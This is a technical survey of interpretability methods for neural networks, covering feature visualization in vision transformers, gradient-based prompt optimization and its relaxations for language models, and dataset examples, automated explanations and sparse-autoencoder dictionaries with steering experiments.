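Kim and colleagues annotated about 6,600 latents across the layers of three vision transformers. Many latents in the early layers looked meaningless when shown with whole photographs, because they respond to a small pattern within a patch or two. Adding the most active patch and the most activating class to the photographs made these latents much easier to interpret.

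With this display, they rated latents and raw neurons without knowing which was which, and 16 people from outside the field did the same. Both groups found latents easier to interpret in every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with latents for things like the gap between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. Close-ups are unlikely to help much with these latents, since a gap is hard to recognize without the objects on either side.

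One latent in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lines up with the patch grid rather than falling across several patches. Feature visualization would probably not reveal this. The usual random shifts move the image relative to the grid at every step, so the optimization tends to produce an image that activates the latent on average over many alignments. The result might well show corners, but a viewer couldn't tell that their exact position matters. A collection of top patches makes this clear because the corner is in the same place in all of them.

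### Optimized images for latents

In *SALVE* (2025), Flovik adapted ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 to ten ImageNet classes, then trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 and on the class token of ViT-B/16. To visualize a latent, he optimized an image to maximize the latent's activation, penalizing the image's squared norm and total variation and applying random shifts, rotations and changes of scale. For one latent, the image changed from noise to round shapes, then to objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball.

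That latent belongs to ResNet-18. For the vision transformer, the paper has only heatmaps, which use gradients to mark the parts of a photograph that influence a latent. They highlight a church for one latent and a spaniel for another. Flovik doesn't explain why there is no optimized picture for the transformer. The regularizers are similar to ones that others had found insufficient on vision transformers, but the paper doesn't report trying to make such a picture.

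The golf ball is also an easy case. With only ten classes, the strongest latents in ResNet-18 each correspond closely to one class, so a picture of such a latent shows little more than a picture of the class output would. Flovik's strongest evidence that the latents matter comes from an edit to the network. When he weakened the connections associated with the "church" latent, the transformer almost stopped recognizing churches, while its accuracy on the other classes barely changed. This shows how the latent affects the output, but not which parts of a church activate it.

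None of these studies compares optimized and real images for the latents of a vision transformer. Zhou and colleagues' 2026 comparison of visualization methods used latents from a convolutional network. The covered-photograph task would suit latents like "Despair" particularly well. If a square covered the floor where the latent is active in one copy and the pills in the other, people who had seen only where the latent is active would tend to choose the wrong copy. An optimized picture would be useful if it led them to the pills more reliably than photographs marked with CaFE's attributions did.

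## Gradient ascent on text: the discrete-input problem and continuous relaxations (2018–2023)

A vision transformer computes its embeddings from pixels, so a slightly different patch gets a slightly different embedding. A language model's embeddings come from a table with one row per token, so the vectors between the rows for "cat" and "dog" don't correspond to any token.

### Swaps instead of small steps

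A search can change a pixel's value by a small amount, but it can change a token only by replacing it with another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹², or about 2.4 × 10⁵⁶, possible 12-token prompts. Each prompt has 12 × 49,999, or about 600,000, neighbours that differ from it in a single token.

Trying all the neighbours is feasible for a small model, though slow. According to *Language Model Features*, an undated page on a personal research site, running every one-token input through the smallest GPT-2, which has 50,257 tokens, takes about two seconds on one graphics card. At that rate, one step of 600,000 inputs would take about 24 seconds, and longer with 12-token inputs, so visualizing one unit over a few hundred steps would take hours. The search could also get stuck where the activation rises only if two tokens change together, and there are about 165 billion ways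 to change two tokens at once.

The gradient seems to offer a shortcut. Backpropagation gives the slope of the activation f with respect to each token's embedding e, and for a swap to a token with embedding e′ the estimated gain is

f(e′) − f(e) ≈ ∇f(e) · (e′ − e)

One backward pass and some multiplication thus give an estimate for all 600,000 swaps. But the estimate is reliable only close to e, and another token's embedding may be far away. Image optimization handles this by taking a small step and computing the gradient again. Text has no valid input between one token and the next where the gradient could be recomputed.

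The regularizers from vision do not carry over to text either. A smoothness penalty would favour one word repeated over and over, whereas neighbouring words in real text usually differ. Jitter breaks up noise in an image, but shifting a prompt by a few positions leaves a meaningless string of tokens intact. Changing random words would break up such a string, but it would also damage real sentences, where a single "not" can reverse the meaning. *Language Model Features* considers smoothness penalties and jitter and finds no obvious universal counterpart for language.

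### A good mixture of two bad words

A continuous relaxation replaces an input token with a weighted mixture of token embeddings, or with any vector at all. The search can then follow the gradient, but it has to round the result to real tokens at the end.

A very small example shows what can go wrong. Let token A have the embedding (1, 0) and token B the embedding (0, 1), and let the unit compute f(x, y) = xy. Either token alone gives 0. A mixture with a share p of A is the vector (p, 1 − p), and its activation is

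f = p(1 − p)

The slope of the activation is 1 − 2p, which is positive below ½ and negative above it. From any starting point, gradient ascent therefore moves to the equal mixture, where the activation is 0.25. Rounding turns the mixture into A or B, and the activation falls to 0.

For the same unit, the estimate for a swap can be misleading. The gradient at A is (y, x) = (0, 1), so the estimated gain from swapping A for B is (0, 1) · (−1, 1) = 1, but the real gain is 0.

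Rounding to the better of the two tokens does not lower f if f is linear, or more generally convex, on the line between them, because no mixture then has a higher value than that token. The activation of a unit deep inside a transformer is not guaranteed to be convex on that line, since attention multiplies queries by keys and values by attention weights.

*Language Model Features* compares exhaustive search with gradient-based optimization on the smallest GPT-2. For four entries of the first block's output, an exhaustive search over single tokens found "Pwr", "Claud", "Peb" and "View". Gradient descent on the embedding returned "for", "im", "G" and "$" instead, and a version with softmax weights also missed all four tokens.

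On the page, optimizing entry 2,000 in Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters produced the word "called", repeated. An untrained model produced the same output, so this result cannot show what the trained models learned. Optimizing the first three entries also produced the first three items in Llama's vocabulary, so the procedure may have been returning the item whose number matched the entry's.

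### Four relaxations of a caption

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, compared several relaxations on Imaginet, a small non-transformer model introduced in *Learning language through pictures* (Chrupała, Kádár and Alishahi, 2015). Imaginet consists of two recurrent networks that share word embeddings and process a caption one word at a time, updating a running state. The visual network predicts features of the captioned photograph after processing the whole caption, while the language network predicts the next word at every position. Poerner and colleagues rebuilt the model with 1,024-dimensional embeddings and trained it on 566,435 captions.

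A matrix X can represent a caption, with one row per position and one column per word in the vocabulary. Each row is *one-hot*, meaning it has a 1 in the column of its word and a 0 everywhere else. The networks receive E = XM, where M is the table of embeddings. The methods relax the one-hot constraint at different points in this computation.

| Method | What the search adjusts | What the network receives |
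|---|---|---|
| Embedding optimization | the vectors E | E |
| Word optimization | any numbers X | XM |
| with softmax | scores X | softmax(X)M |
| with Gumbel-softmax | scores X | a noisy, increasingly sharp version of softmax(X), times M |

Embedding optimization produced vectors whose cosine with the nearest real word averaged only 0.24, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Plain word optimization can make the entries of X very large or negative, while the networks were trained on zeros and ones. The softmax makes the weights at each position positive and sum to one, but the best result may still be a mixture of many words.

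### How Gumbel-softmax turns a mixture into a word

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, developed this technique for networks that have to make discrete choices during training. Applied to the input, it works as follows at each position:

1. The softmax turns the scores into a probability πᵥ for every word v.
2. For every word, the computer draws a number u between 0 and 1 at random and computes the noise gᵥ = −log(−log u).
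3. It adds the noise to log πᵥ, divides by a temperature τ and applies the softmax again:

   pᵥ = exp((log πᵥ + gᵥ)/τ) / Σ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all words j.
4. The network receives the mixture of embeddings with weights pᵥ, and backpropagation computes the gradient with respect to the scores.
5. The search updates the scores, draws new noise and repeats, slowly lowering τ.

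The formula for the noise is chosen so that the word with the largest value of log πᵥ + gᵥ is a random draw from π. A word with a probability of 0.3 therefore has the largest value 30% of the time. The temperature determines that word's share of the mixture. Suppose the probabilities of "cat", "dog" and "bus" are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise values are 0.1, 1.0 and −0.3.

| Temperature | cat | dog | bus |
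|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the network receives almost pure "dog", though with other noise it would more often receive almost pure "cat". The search therefore maximizes an average over random draws, as it does with random transformations of an image. At low temperatures, nearly every draw is a real word.

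This removes the false peak in the example with A and B. With equal probabilities and a low temperature, the network receives an input close to (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the activation stays near 0. But Jang and colleagues point out that gradients vary a lot from draw to draw at low temperatures, while higher temperatures give steadier gradients but inputs that are less like words. They therefore start with a high temperature and finish with a low one.

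### Word salads that beat the corpus

Poerner and colleagues used corpus search as their baseline. To make the comparison fair, they rounded every optimized input to real words before measuring its activation. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016) had already used corpus search in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, running captions through Imaginet and collecting the contexts that most activated each hidden unit.

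They tested 160 randomly chosen output units, and also groups of hidden units, because a single hidden unit reaches its maximum too easily. After rounding, the first three relaxations in the table did worse than corpus search. Gumbel-softmax beat corpus search on both kinds of unit in both networks (p < 0.001 in each case). In the seven examples they published, its five-word inputs activated the unit 16% to 43% more than the best five words from the corpus. Four of these examples follow, with misspellings kept from the captions' vocabulary.

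| Output unit | Corpus search | Gumbel-softmax | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual network, unit 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 48.44 / 64.46 |
| Language network, "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 13.28 / 17.54 |
| Language network, "race" | finish line at a horse | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 9.45 / 13.32 |
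| Language network, "left" | a giraffe looks to its | fest stares stares to their | 10.64 / 13.22 |

The examples bear on a claim about syntax by Kádár and colleagues, who had removed one word of a caption at a time and measured how much the network's final state changed. The visual network responded mostly to missing nouns, whereas the language network was comparatively more sensitive to prepositions and determiners, so they concluded that it relied more on syntax. Corpus search can't test this well because captions are nearly always grammatical, and a unit's top captions will therefore contain words like "a" and "and" whether or not the unit uses them.

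Optimized inputs have no such bias. Those for the visual network rarely contained function words, which suggests that it ignores them. Some of those for the language network ended in phrases such as "under an" or "to their", directly before the predicted word. Poerner and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has learned some syntax. The evidence is modest because the words before these phrases are in no grammatical order, and a simple table of which words tend to follow "under an" would also rank "umbrella" highly.

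The input for "race" shows another advantage. It mentions both horses and motorcycles, while the best caption mentions only a horse, because hardly any real caption describes both kinds of race. Olah and colleagues had claimed the same advantage for optimized images.

Poerner and colleagues assume that inputs with higher activation represent a unit better, but the noise produced by unregularized image optimization had already cast doubt on this. Nobody tested whether "fangs" and "raspberries" reveal something about unit 315 or are just noise. Gumbel-softmax guarantees that the final output consists of real words, but it does nothing to make them form a sentence.

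### What happened when BERT dreamed

*What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020), an article from Google's PAIR group, tried Gumbel-softmax on a transformer. BERT, which Google published in 2018, reads all the tokens of a sentence together, and each can affect the tokens on either side. Each search started from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated the neuron, so it began at a high activation and could improve on it without restriction.

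During the search, Bäuerle and Wexler tracked the activation for the token mixtures that BERT received and the activation after replacing each mixture with its top-ranked token. The mixtures produced much higher activations at first, and the two values converged as the temperature fell. In one successful run, the activation for real tokens rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, though the sentence quickly turned into gibberish. In other runs, the search ended with a lower activation than that of the corpus sentence it had started from. Changing one word worked more often than changing a whole sentence, but still not reliably. Bäuerle and Wexler do not say how many runs succeeded.

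Because the search changed only one word, the researchers could compare its result with every token in the vocabulary. For one neuron, the best token was "hands", but the search gave it a very low weight while the temperature was still high. It ended up choosing between the word pieces "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much.

An extension of the earlier example reproduces this failure. Add a token C, give A, B and C the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let the unit compute

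f(x, y, z) = xy + 0.2z

C is the best token, with an activation of 0.2, while A and B alone still give 0. If the search starts with equal weights of ⅓, the slopes for A, B and C are ⅓, ⅓ and 0.2, so it takes weight away from C and moves towards an equal mixture of A and B, which gives 0.25. As the temperature falls, that mixture has to become A or B, and the activation drops to 0. Even then, the gradient at A doesn't lead back to C, because the slope towards B is 1 and the slope towards C is only 0.2.

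Bäuerle and Wexler also suspected that some neurons are too specialized for gradient ascent. The word "for" strongly activated one neuron, but none of the nearby tokens they displayed was among the 30 that activated it most. If a token's neighbours have little effect on the neuron, the gradient does little to guide the search toward that token until the search is already close.

They had much more success with a related task. They saved a whole layer's activations for a sentence, then started from random words and searched for an input that reproduced them. The search recovered most of the words when it used early layers, but with later layers it sometimes returned related words, such as "interests" for "duties" and "venues" for "sites". Bäuerle and Wexler conclude that their approach has no major conceptual flaw. The result also suggests that the objective matters as much as the relaxation,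 because a whole layer gives the search hundreds of numbers per token, all of which the original sentence matches, while a single neuron gives it only one.

### Feature textualization

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, objected to forcing the input to become words. If a neuron responds most to something between words, or far away from all of them, Gumbel-softmax cannot find it. Their procedure for BERT has five steps:

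1. Choose a neuron or a group of neurons.
2. Choose how many token positions to optimize. They used one.
3. Fill each position with a random vector of 30,522 numbers, one for each item in BERT's vocabulary, and put BERT's usual start and end markers around them.
4. Run this input through BERT, keeping the weights and the markers fixed.
5. Change the vectors by gradient ascent on the neuron's activation.

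Steps 4 and 5 repeat 5,000 times. The numbers in the embedding may take any value, so this is Poerner's word optimization without the softmax or the final rounding. Instead of rounding, Baeumel and colleagues compared the resulting embedding with the embeddings of real words.

They ran this for 924 neurons spread over all 12 layers. The optimized inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best single word for each neuron, found by trying the whole vocabulary. The optimized vectors were only 1.29 times as long as those of the best words, so length explains little of this 33-fold gap. The average cosine similarity between an optimized vector and its nearest word was 0.124, and for 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word was not the one that activated the neuron most.

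*Language Model Features* criticizes this kind of comparison because cosines tend to be smaller in spaces with more dimensions, so a low value need not mean that a vector is unlike a word. For scale, Baeumel and colleagues report that in BERT the cosine of "sofa" is 0.67 with "couch", 0.33 with "pillows" and 0.15 with "unit". In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a given word varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036. If the 30,522 words were independent, the closest one would have a cosine about four standard deviations above zero, near 0.15. Word embeddings aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the optimized vectors were no closer to a word than random vectors would have been.

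Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT do not encode words. They regard the unconstrained vectors as the most faithful account of a neuron, and note that words reach only about 3% of its potential activation. But they concede that the vectors may be adversarial inputs, which unregularized search also tends to produce on images. A neuron that responds to only one word could still respond about 33 times as strongly to a vector that never occurs.

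The choice of units also calls for caution. Baeumel and colleagues measured the 768 outputs of each layer's last dense step, after the feed-forward layer has narrowed its vector again. These outputs correspond to the entries that gave unreadable pictures in vision transformers, where the axes may be arbitrary. They did not test the neurons in the widened part of the layer. They also used a single word with no context, so they could not have detected a neuron's response to a phrase.

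The method could recover words from larger groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, Baeumel and colleagues found the neurons that the word activated most, relative to the highest activation that any word in the vocabulary produced. They then optimized an input for the whole group. The word nearest to the optimized input was never the original with 10 neurons, but it was the original in 48% of cases with 100 neurons, 67% with 250 and 65% with 450.

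They suggest that BERT may encode words in clusters of 250 to 450 neurons. However, they chose the neurons that the word itself activated most, which they acknowledge may seem circular. The experiment resembles reconstructing a sentence from a layer's activations. A list of a word's 250 most activated neurons describes the word in fairly close detail, and the search finds the word that fits the list. The result may therefore show how many neurons are enough to *identify* a word among 30,522, rather than how many BERT uses to store it.

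### From words to sentences

Baeumel and colleagues saw the need for a regularizer that pulls vectors towards real words, and one increased the similarity in early experiments. In 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins used this kind of penalty on GPT models, optimizing embeddings of a fixed length and penalizing their distance to the nearest token. They wanted to find prompts that lead to a chosen completion, so they maximized an output rather than a hidden unit. According to a later post, *evolutionary prompt optimization for sae feature*, the method needed a lot of tuning, and its prompts made so little sense that they were closer to adversarial examples than to feature visualization.

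Each method dealt with part of the problem. The softmax kept the weights in the range of real inputs but allowed mixtures to survive until rounding. Gumbel-softmax gradually turned the mixtures into words, which closed the gap by the end. However, the search direction was still computed from mixtures, and on BERT that often led away from the best token. Feature textualization avoided rounding by not requiring the result to be words, but it produced vectors that nobody can read. None of these methods favoured fluent text. *ContextBench* (2025) credits the early relaxations with "partial success on smaller LMs", which seems accurate for Imaginet but overstated for BERT.

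*Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) optimizes a mixture of tokens to find a label that describes a feature, instead of an input that activates it. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) wrote that nobody had yet applied feature visualization successfully to language models, because their inputs are discrete. To find inputs that activate a feature, they searched over actual tokens and made fluency part of the objective. *ADAPT* (2026) also searches for prompts.

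## The turn to dataset examples and dictionary learning in language models (2021–2026)

Gradient ascent on text had produced word salads and vectors that matched no word, so most researchers who wanted to know what a unit in a language model responds to searched a corpus instead. Kádár and colleagues had already done this with captions, and the procedure has changed little since:

1. Run a large collection of text through the model.
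2. Record the activation of every unit of interest at every token.
3. For each unit, keep the excerpts with the highest activations, and preferably a random sample of weaker ones.
4. Display the excerpts with each token shaded according to its activation.

The shading helps readers find what caused an activation. In a model that processes text from left to right, activations don't depend on later tokens, so the cause must be at the shaded token or before it. In BERT, as in a vision transformer, the cause could be anywhere in the input.

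Running a model on a large corpus takes a lot of compute, but a single pass covers every unit, whereas prompt optimization has to be rerun for each one. *ADAPT* takes about 80 seconds per latent on a model with 2 billion parameters. At that speed, a single graphics card would need about 30 years for a dictionary of 12 million latents. Corpus search loses this advantage when someone wants to understand only a few units, or a direction for which nobody has searched a corpus yet.

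A corpus search also returns text that people wrote, so it needs no regularizer. It can show a unit's ordinary activations as well as its highest ones. As with images, though, if two things always occur together, such as a topic and a language, the examples can't show which one activates the unit. The corpus is usually smaller than the model's training data, so it may contain few good examples for a given unit.

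*ADAPT* gives the discreteness of text as the main reason feature visualization remained rare in language models, as Thompson and colleagues had before it. Both groups were developing prompt-search methods. The reasons other teams turned to dictionary learning have to be inferred from their work. They knew about feature visualization, because Olah, the first author of the 2017 article, is also an author of the two Anthropic papers on dictionary learning discussed below. They had thousands and later millions of units to label, which favours corpus search, and they could look for causes by editing texts by hand or by changing activations inside the model.

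### One neuron in four corpora

The best-known warning about dataset examples in language models comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). They looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among Quora questions, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Anyone who had searched only one of these corpora would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron responds to.

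The full study used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, Bolukbasi and colleagues took the final vector of the class token, which BERT adds to every input, and treated each of its 768 entries as a neuron. They also tested random directions, ranking sentences by the inner product of each sentence's vector with the direction. Annotators saw sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether a set contained the top sentences for a neuron or direction, or was chosen at random.

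| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns changed from corpus to corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Their results for the four corpora include 25 sets of sentences for neurons in total, so this average probably covers fewer than 25 neurons.

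Suppose, for example, that a unit adds up how much a sentence is about songs and how much it is about dates. In a corpus full of questions about music, the sentences that activate it most will be about songs, and in an encyclopedia they will be about dates. Both kinds of sentence do activate the unit, but an illusion can arise if a researcher assumes that one corpus contains everything that activates it.

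Bolukbasi and colleagues found signs of this in BERT. A linear classifier could tell from a sentence's vector which corpus it came from, with high accuracy, so each corpus covers its own region of the space. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest out in any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, even if the direction means nothing. A few unusual sentences also appear repeatedly among the top examples. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most distant 1% of the Quora sentences accounted for 48% of all top activations. But the illusion persisted without these outliers. Some of the patterns may also have been subjective, since the annotator who found the most patterns per set, out of six, found almost three times as many as the one who found the fewest.

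Still, some directions had a consistent meaning. For 915 common tokens, the researchers checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent from the lowest fifth of a neuron's activations to the highest. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron and token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four corpora, but chance would produce almost none. Baeumel and colleagues summarize the paper as concluding that no concept found in a dataset reflects what a neuron encodes, but these results don't support such a strong claim.

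The entries of BERT's final vector may again be largely arbitrary axes. Consistent with this, random directions produced the illusion just as often as neurons did. The study therefore can't show how badly the illusion affects neurons inside the feed-forward layers or more carefully chosen units.

### Having a language model read the examples

Reading examples by hand is slow, and a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 based each explanation on the corpus excerpts that activated the neuron most, with the activation shown for every token. Then, given only the explanation and some other text, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The explanation's score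 was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

According to Bau Lab's summary *Automated Interpretability*, GPT-4 wrote better explanations from strongly activating excerpts than from random ones. The OpenAI researchers worried that an explanation could help GPT-4 predict activations while making no sense to people, so they checked that people preferred higher-scoring explanations.

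Over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledges that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, that GPT-4's explanations were worse than human ones, and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Scores rose after GPT-4 was asked for counterexamples, these were tested, and the explanations were revised.

A label that is too broad can also get a high score. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the scoring text consists of 100 tokens from the feature's top excerpts, with five instances of "stop", all after "don't". The label "the word stop" then predicts every activation correctly and gets a correlation of 1. Now add 100 tokens of ordinary text with five more instances of "stop", none of which activates the feature.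 Half of the label's positive predictions are now wrong, but the correlation is still 0.70. EleutherAI therefore recommends measuring both *precision*, the share of texts matching the label that activate the feature, and *recall*, the share of activating texts that match the label. It considers correlation scoring to favour recall.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested OpenAI's explanations more strictly. It checked whether a neuron activates on all texts that mention the concept in its explanation and on no others, and whether the neuron has the effect that the explanation implies. For example, if a neuron represents years, replacing its activation with the one it has for a different year should change the model's behaviour accordingly. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the implied effect.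 The paper covered the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had rated best explained, so explanations of the remaining neurons are unlikely to do better.

The labels could be bad because GPT-4 interprets the examples poorly or because the neurons have no short description. OpenAI considered the second explanation too, since a neuron might represent many distinct concepts at once.

### Replacing the neuron

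If superposition is the problem, a better display won't help, whether it shows dataset examples or optimized text. A toy model with two neurons makes this concrete. Suppose Arabic text produces the activations (1, 0), Korean text (0, 1) and DNA sequences (0.7, 0.7). Let h₁ and h₂ be the activations of the two neurons, and define three latents:

Arabic = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

Korean = ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

DNA = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.2)

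| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Arabic latent | Korean latent | DNA latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Korean | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DNA | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Neuron 1's top examples would all be Arabic, and a search for its best input would also find Arabic, so neither method would reveal that the neuron also helps represent DNA. The latents separate all three kinds of text with only two neurons because the three rarely occur at the same token. If Arabic and Korean occurred at the same token, the activations would be (1, 1), and the DNA latent would fire by mistake.

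Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, looked for such latents in a one-block transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, developed the same approach in parallel.

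One latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the tokens in the corpus but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active. The share was 25% at the latent's weakest activations and 98% at activations above 5. The latent had no counterpart among the neurons. Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 examples for every neuron and found only one that contained Arabic. The neuron whose activations correlated best with the latent responded to a mixture of languages other than English.

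However, the latent doesn't fire on all Arabic text. In a random sample, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different latent fired on exactly those. A list of top examples can't show this, because it contains only text on which the latent fires.

### Looking beyond the top examples

Bricken and colleagues thought their earlier work had relied too much on top examples, because a neuron that responds to several things can seem to respond to only one when only its strongest activations are visible. They therefore divided each unit's activations into 11 equal intervals from zero to the maximum and sampled from all of them. One author, who did not know which units were neurons and which were latents, scored 412 intervals from 162 units. The score reflected how specific the explanation was and how well it fitted both the examples and the tokens that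 the unit made more likely. They considered a unit quite interpretable if it scored above 8. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the scorer could not form a hypothesis.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, also explained the latents and predicted their activations, as GPT-4 had done for neurons. It saw excerpts from the whole range of activations, and its predictions were much better for latents than for neurons. In another test, it used its explanation to judge whether a unit would make a given token more likely, and was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is particularly useful because the sparse autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on how the model uses them afterwards.

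The dictionary might still reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its latents responded to a single token. Others fired in contexts such as code or LaTeX, but on subsets of those contexts that the researchers could not make sense of. So a latent that fires on one particular word is weak evidence that the model has learned anything. According to *ADAPT*, a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues reported that methods based on correlation can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

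### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

It was unclear whether a method tested on a one-block model would work on a large language model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

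The researchers interpreted each latent from its top 20 excerpts. For one latent, nearly all of these mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. To check such interpretations, they had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well the text matched the interpretation for about 1,000 activations of a latent, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched well for the four latents they tested, all chosen because they were easy to interpret. Weak activations matched less well; the bridge latent, for instance, also fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

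*Scaling Monosemanticity* also compared random latents with random feed-forward neurons and again found the latents more interpretable. Of the latents tested, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

Examples from a corpus were not always enough to interpret a latent. One latent fired on Python code in which the variable "right" was misspelled "rihgt". It might have been responding to Python, to misspellings or to errors, so the researchers wrote their own test inputs. The latent fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not when "rihgt" appeared in English directions for a walk. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid input to a function. They concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code.

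In a sense, this is feature visualization by hand, because someone constructs an input to find out what activates the unit. A hand-written test is readable and can separate two explanations that always go together in the corpus. But it can only test explanations somebody has thought of, whereas an optimizer can find something nobody expected.

### What steering adds

Dataset examples show when a latent fires but not how it affects the model's output, so both Anthropic papers changed the values of latents and observed the results. Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero while the one-block model processed Arabic text, which made it worse at predicting the Arabic tokens. They also held latents at a high value while the model generated text, and the text matched their interpretations of those latents.

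In Claude 3 Sonnet, the results were more striking:

| Latent | Value, relative to its highest observed activation | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times | claimed to be the bridge |
| Errors in code | 3 times | reported an error in correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 times | gave the output that faulty code would have had without its error |
| Addition | 5 times | said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3 |

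With the error latent set to a negative value and a small change to the prompt, the model rewrote the code without the mistake, though this depended on the prompt's exact wording. The interpretations came from examples alone, so they could easily have failed these tests. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reasonably treats the results as strong evidence that the interpretations match how the model uses the latents.

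Steering shows what happens after a latent becomes active, whereas feature visualization looks for what activates it. The sparse autoencoder's encoder determines when a latent fires, while steering adds the latent's decoder direction to the residual stream. If the bridge latent also responded to some rare kind of text unrelated to bridges, steering would not reveal this, because the model would still talk about the bridge. The top 20 excerpts might not include the rare text either.

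Setting a latent to five or ten times its highest observed value also takes the model outside its normal operating range, just as optimized images usually activate a unit more strongly than any photograph can. Setting the latent to zero is less extreme, but it only shows the latent's effect on texts where it is active.

### What the dictionaries leave out

A dictionary can also lack a latent for the concept a researcher is interested in. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Rare concepts were much less likely to have their own latent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates from the pattern across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. The model can still represent such a concept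 as a combination of others, for example as a large city in New York State other than the capital, but then no single latent would have examples that show it.

It is also harder to check whether a latent fires whenever its concept is present than whether the concept is present when the latent fires. The researchers had no unbiased way to generate texts about a concept, so they ran only a basic check that the bridge latent fired on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages.

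In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from using sparse autoencoders for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. On kinds of requests that were absent from the training data, classifiers that used the autoencoders' latents did worse than a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. The team decided to make sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research.

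This result weakens the case for treating the dictionary as a complete list of what a model represents. The labels of individual latents can still be correct, because a latent can have a clear meaning but be a poor detector if it covers only part of a concept. A linear probe can find a direction that the dictionary has split among many latents or missed altogether, and that direction comes with no ready-made examples to help interpret it. Prompt optimization might be more useful for such directions than for latents that thousands of excerpts already illustrate.

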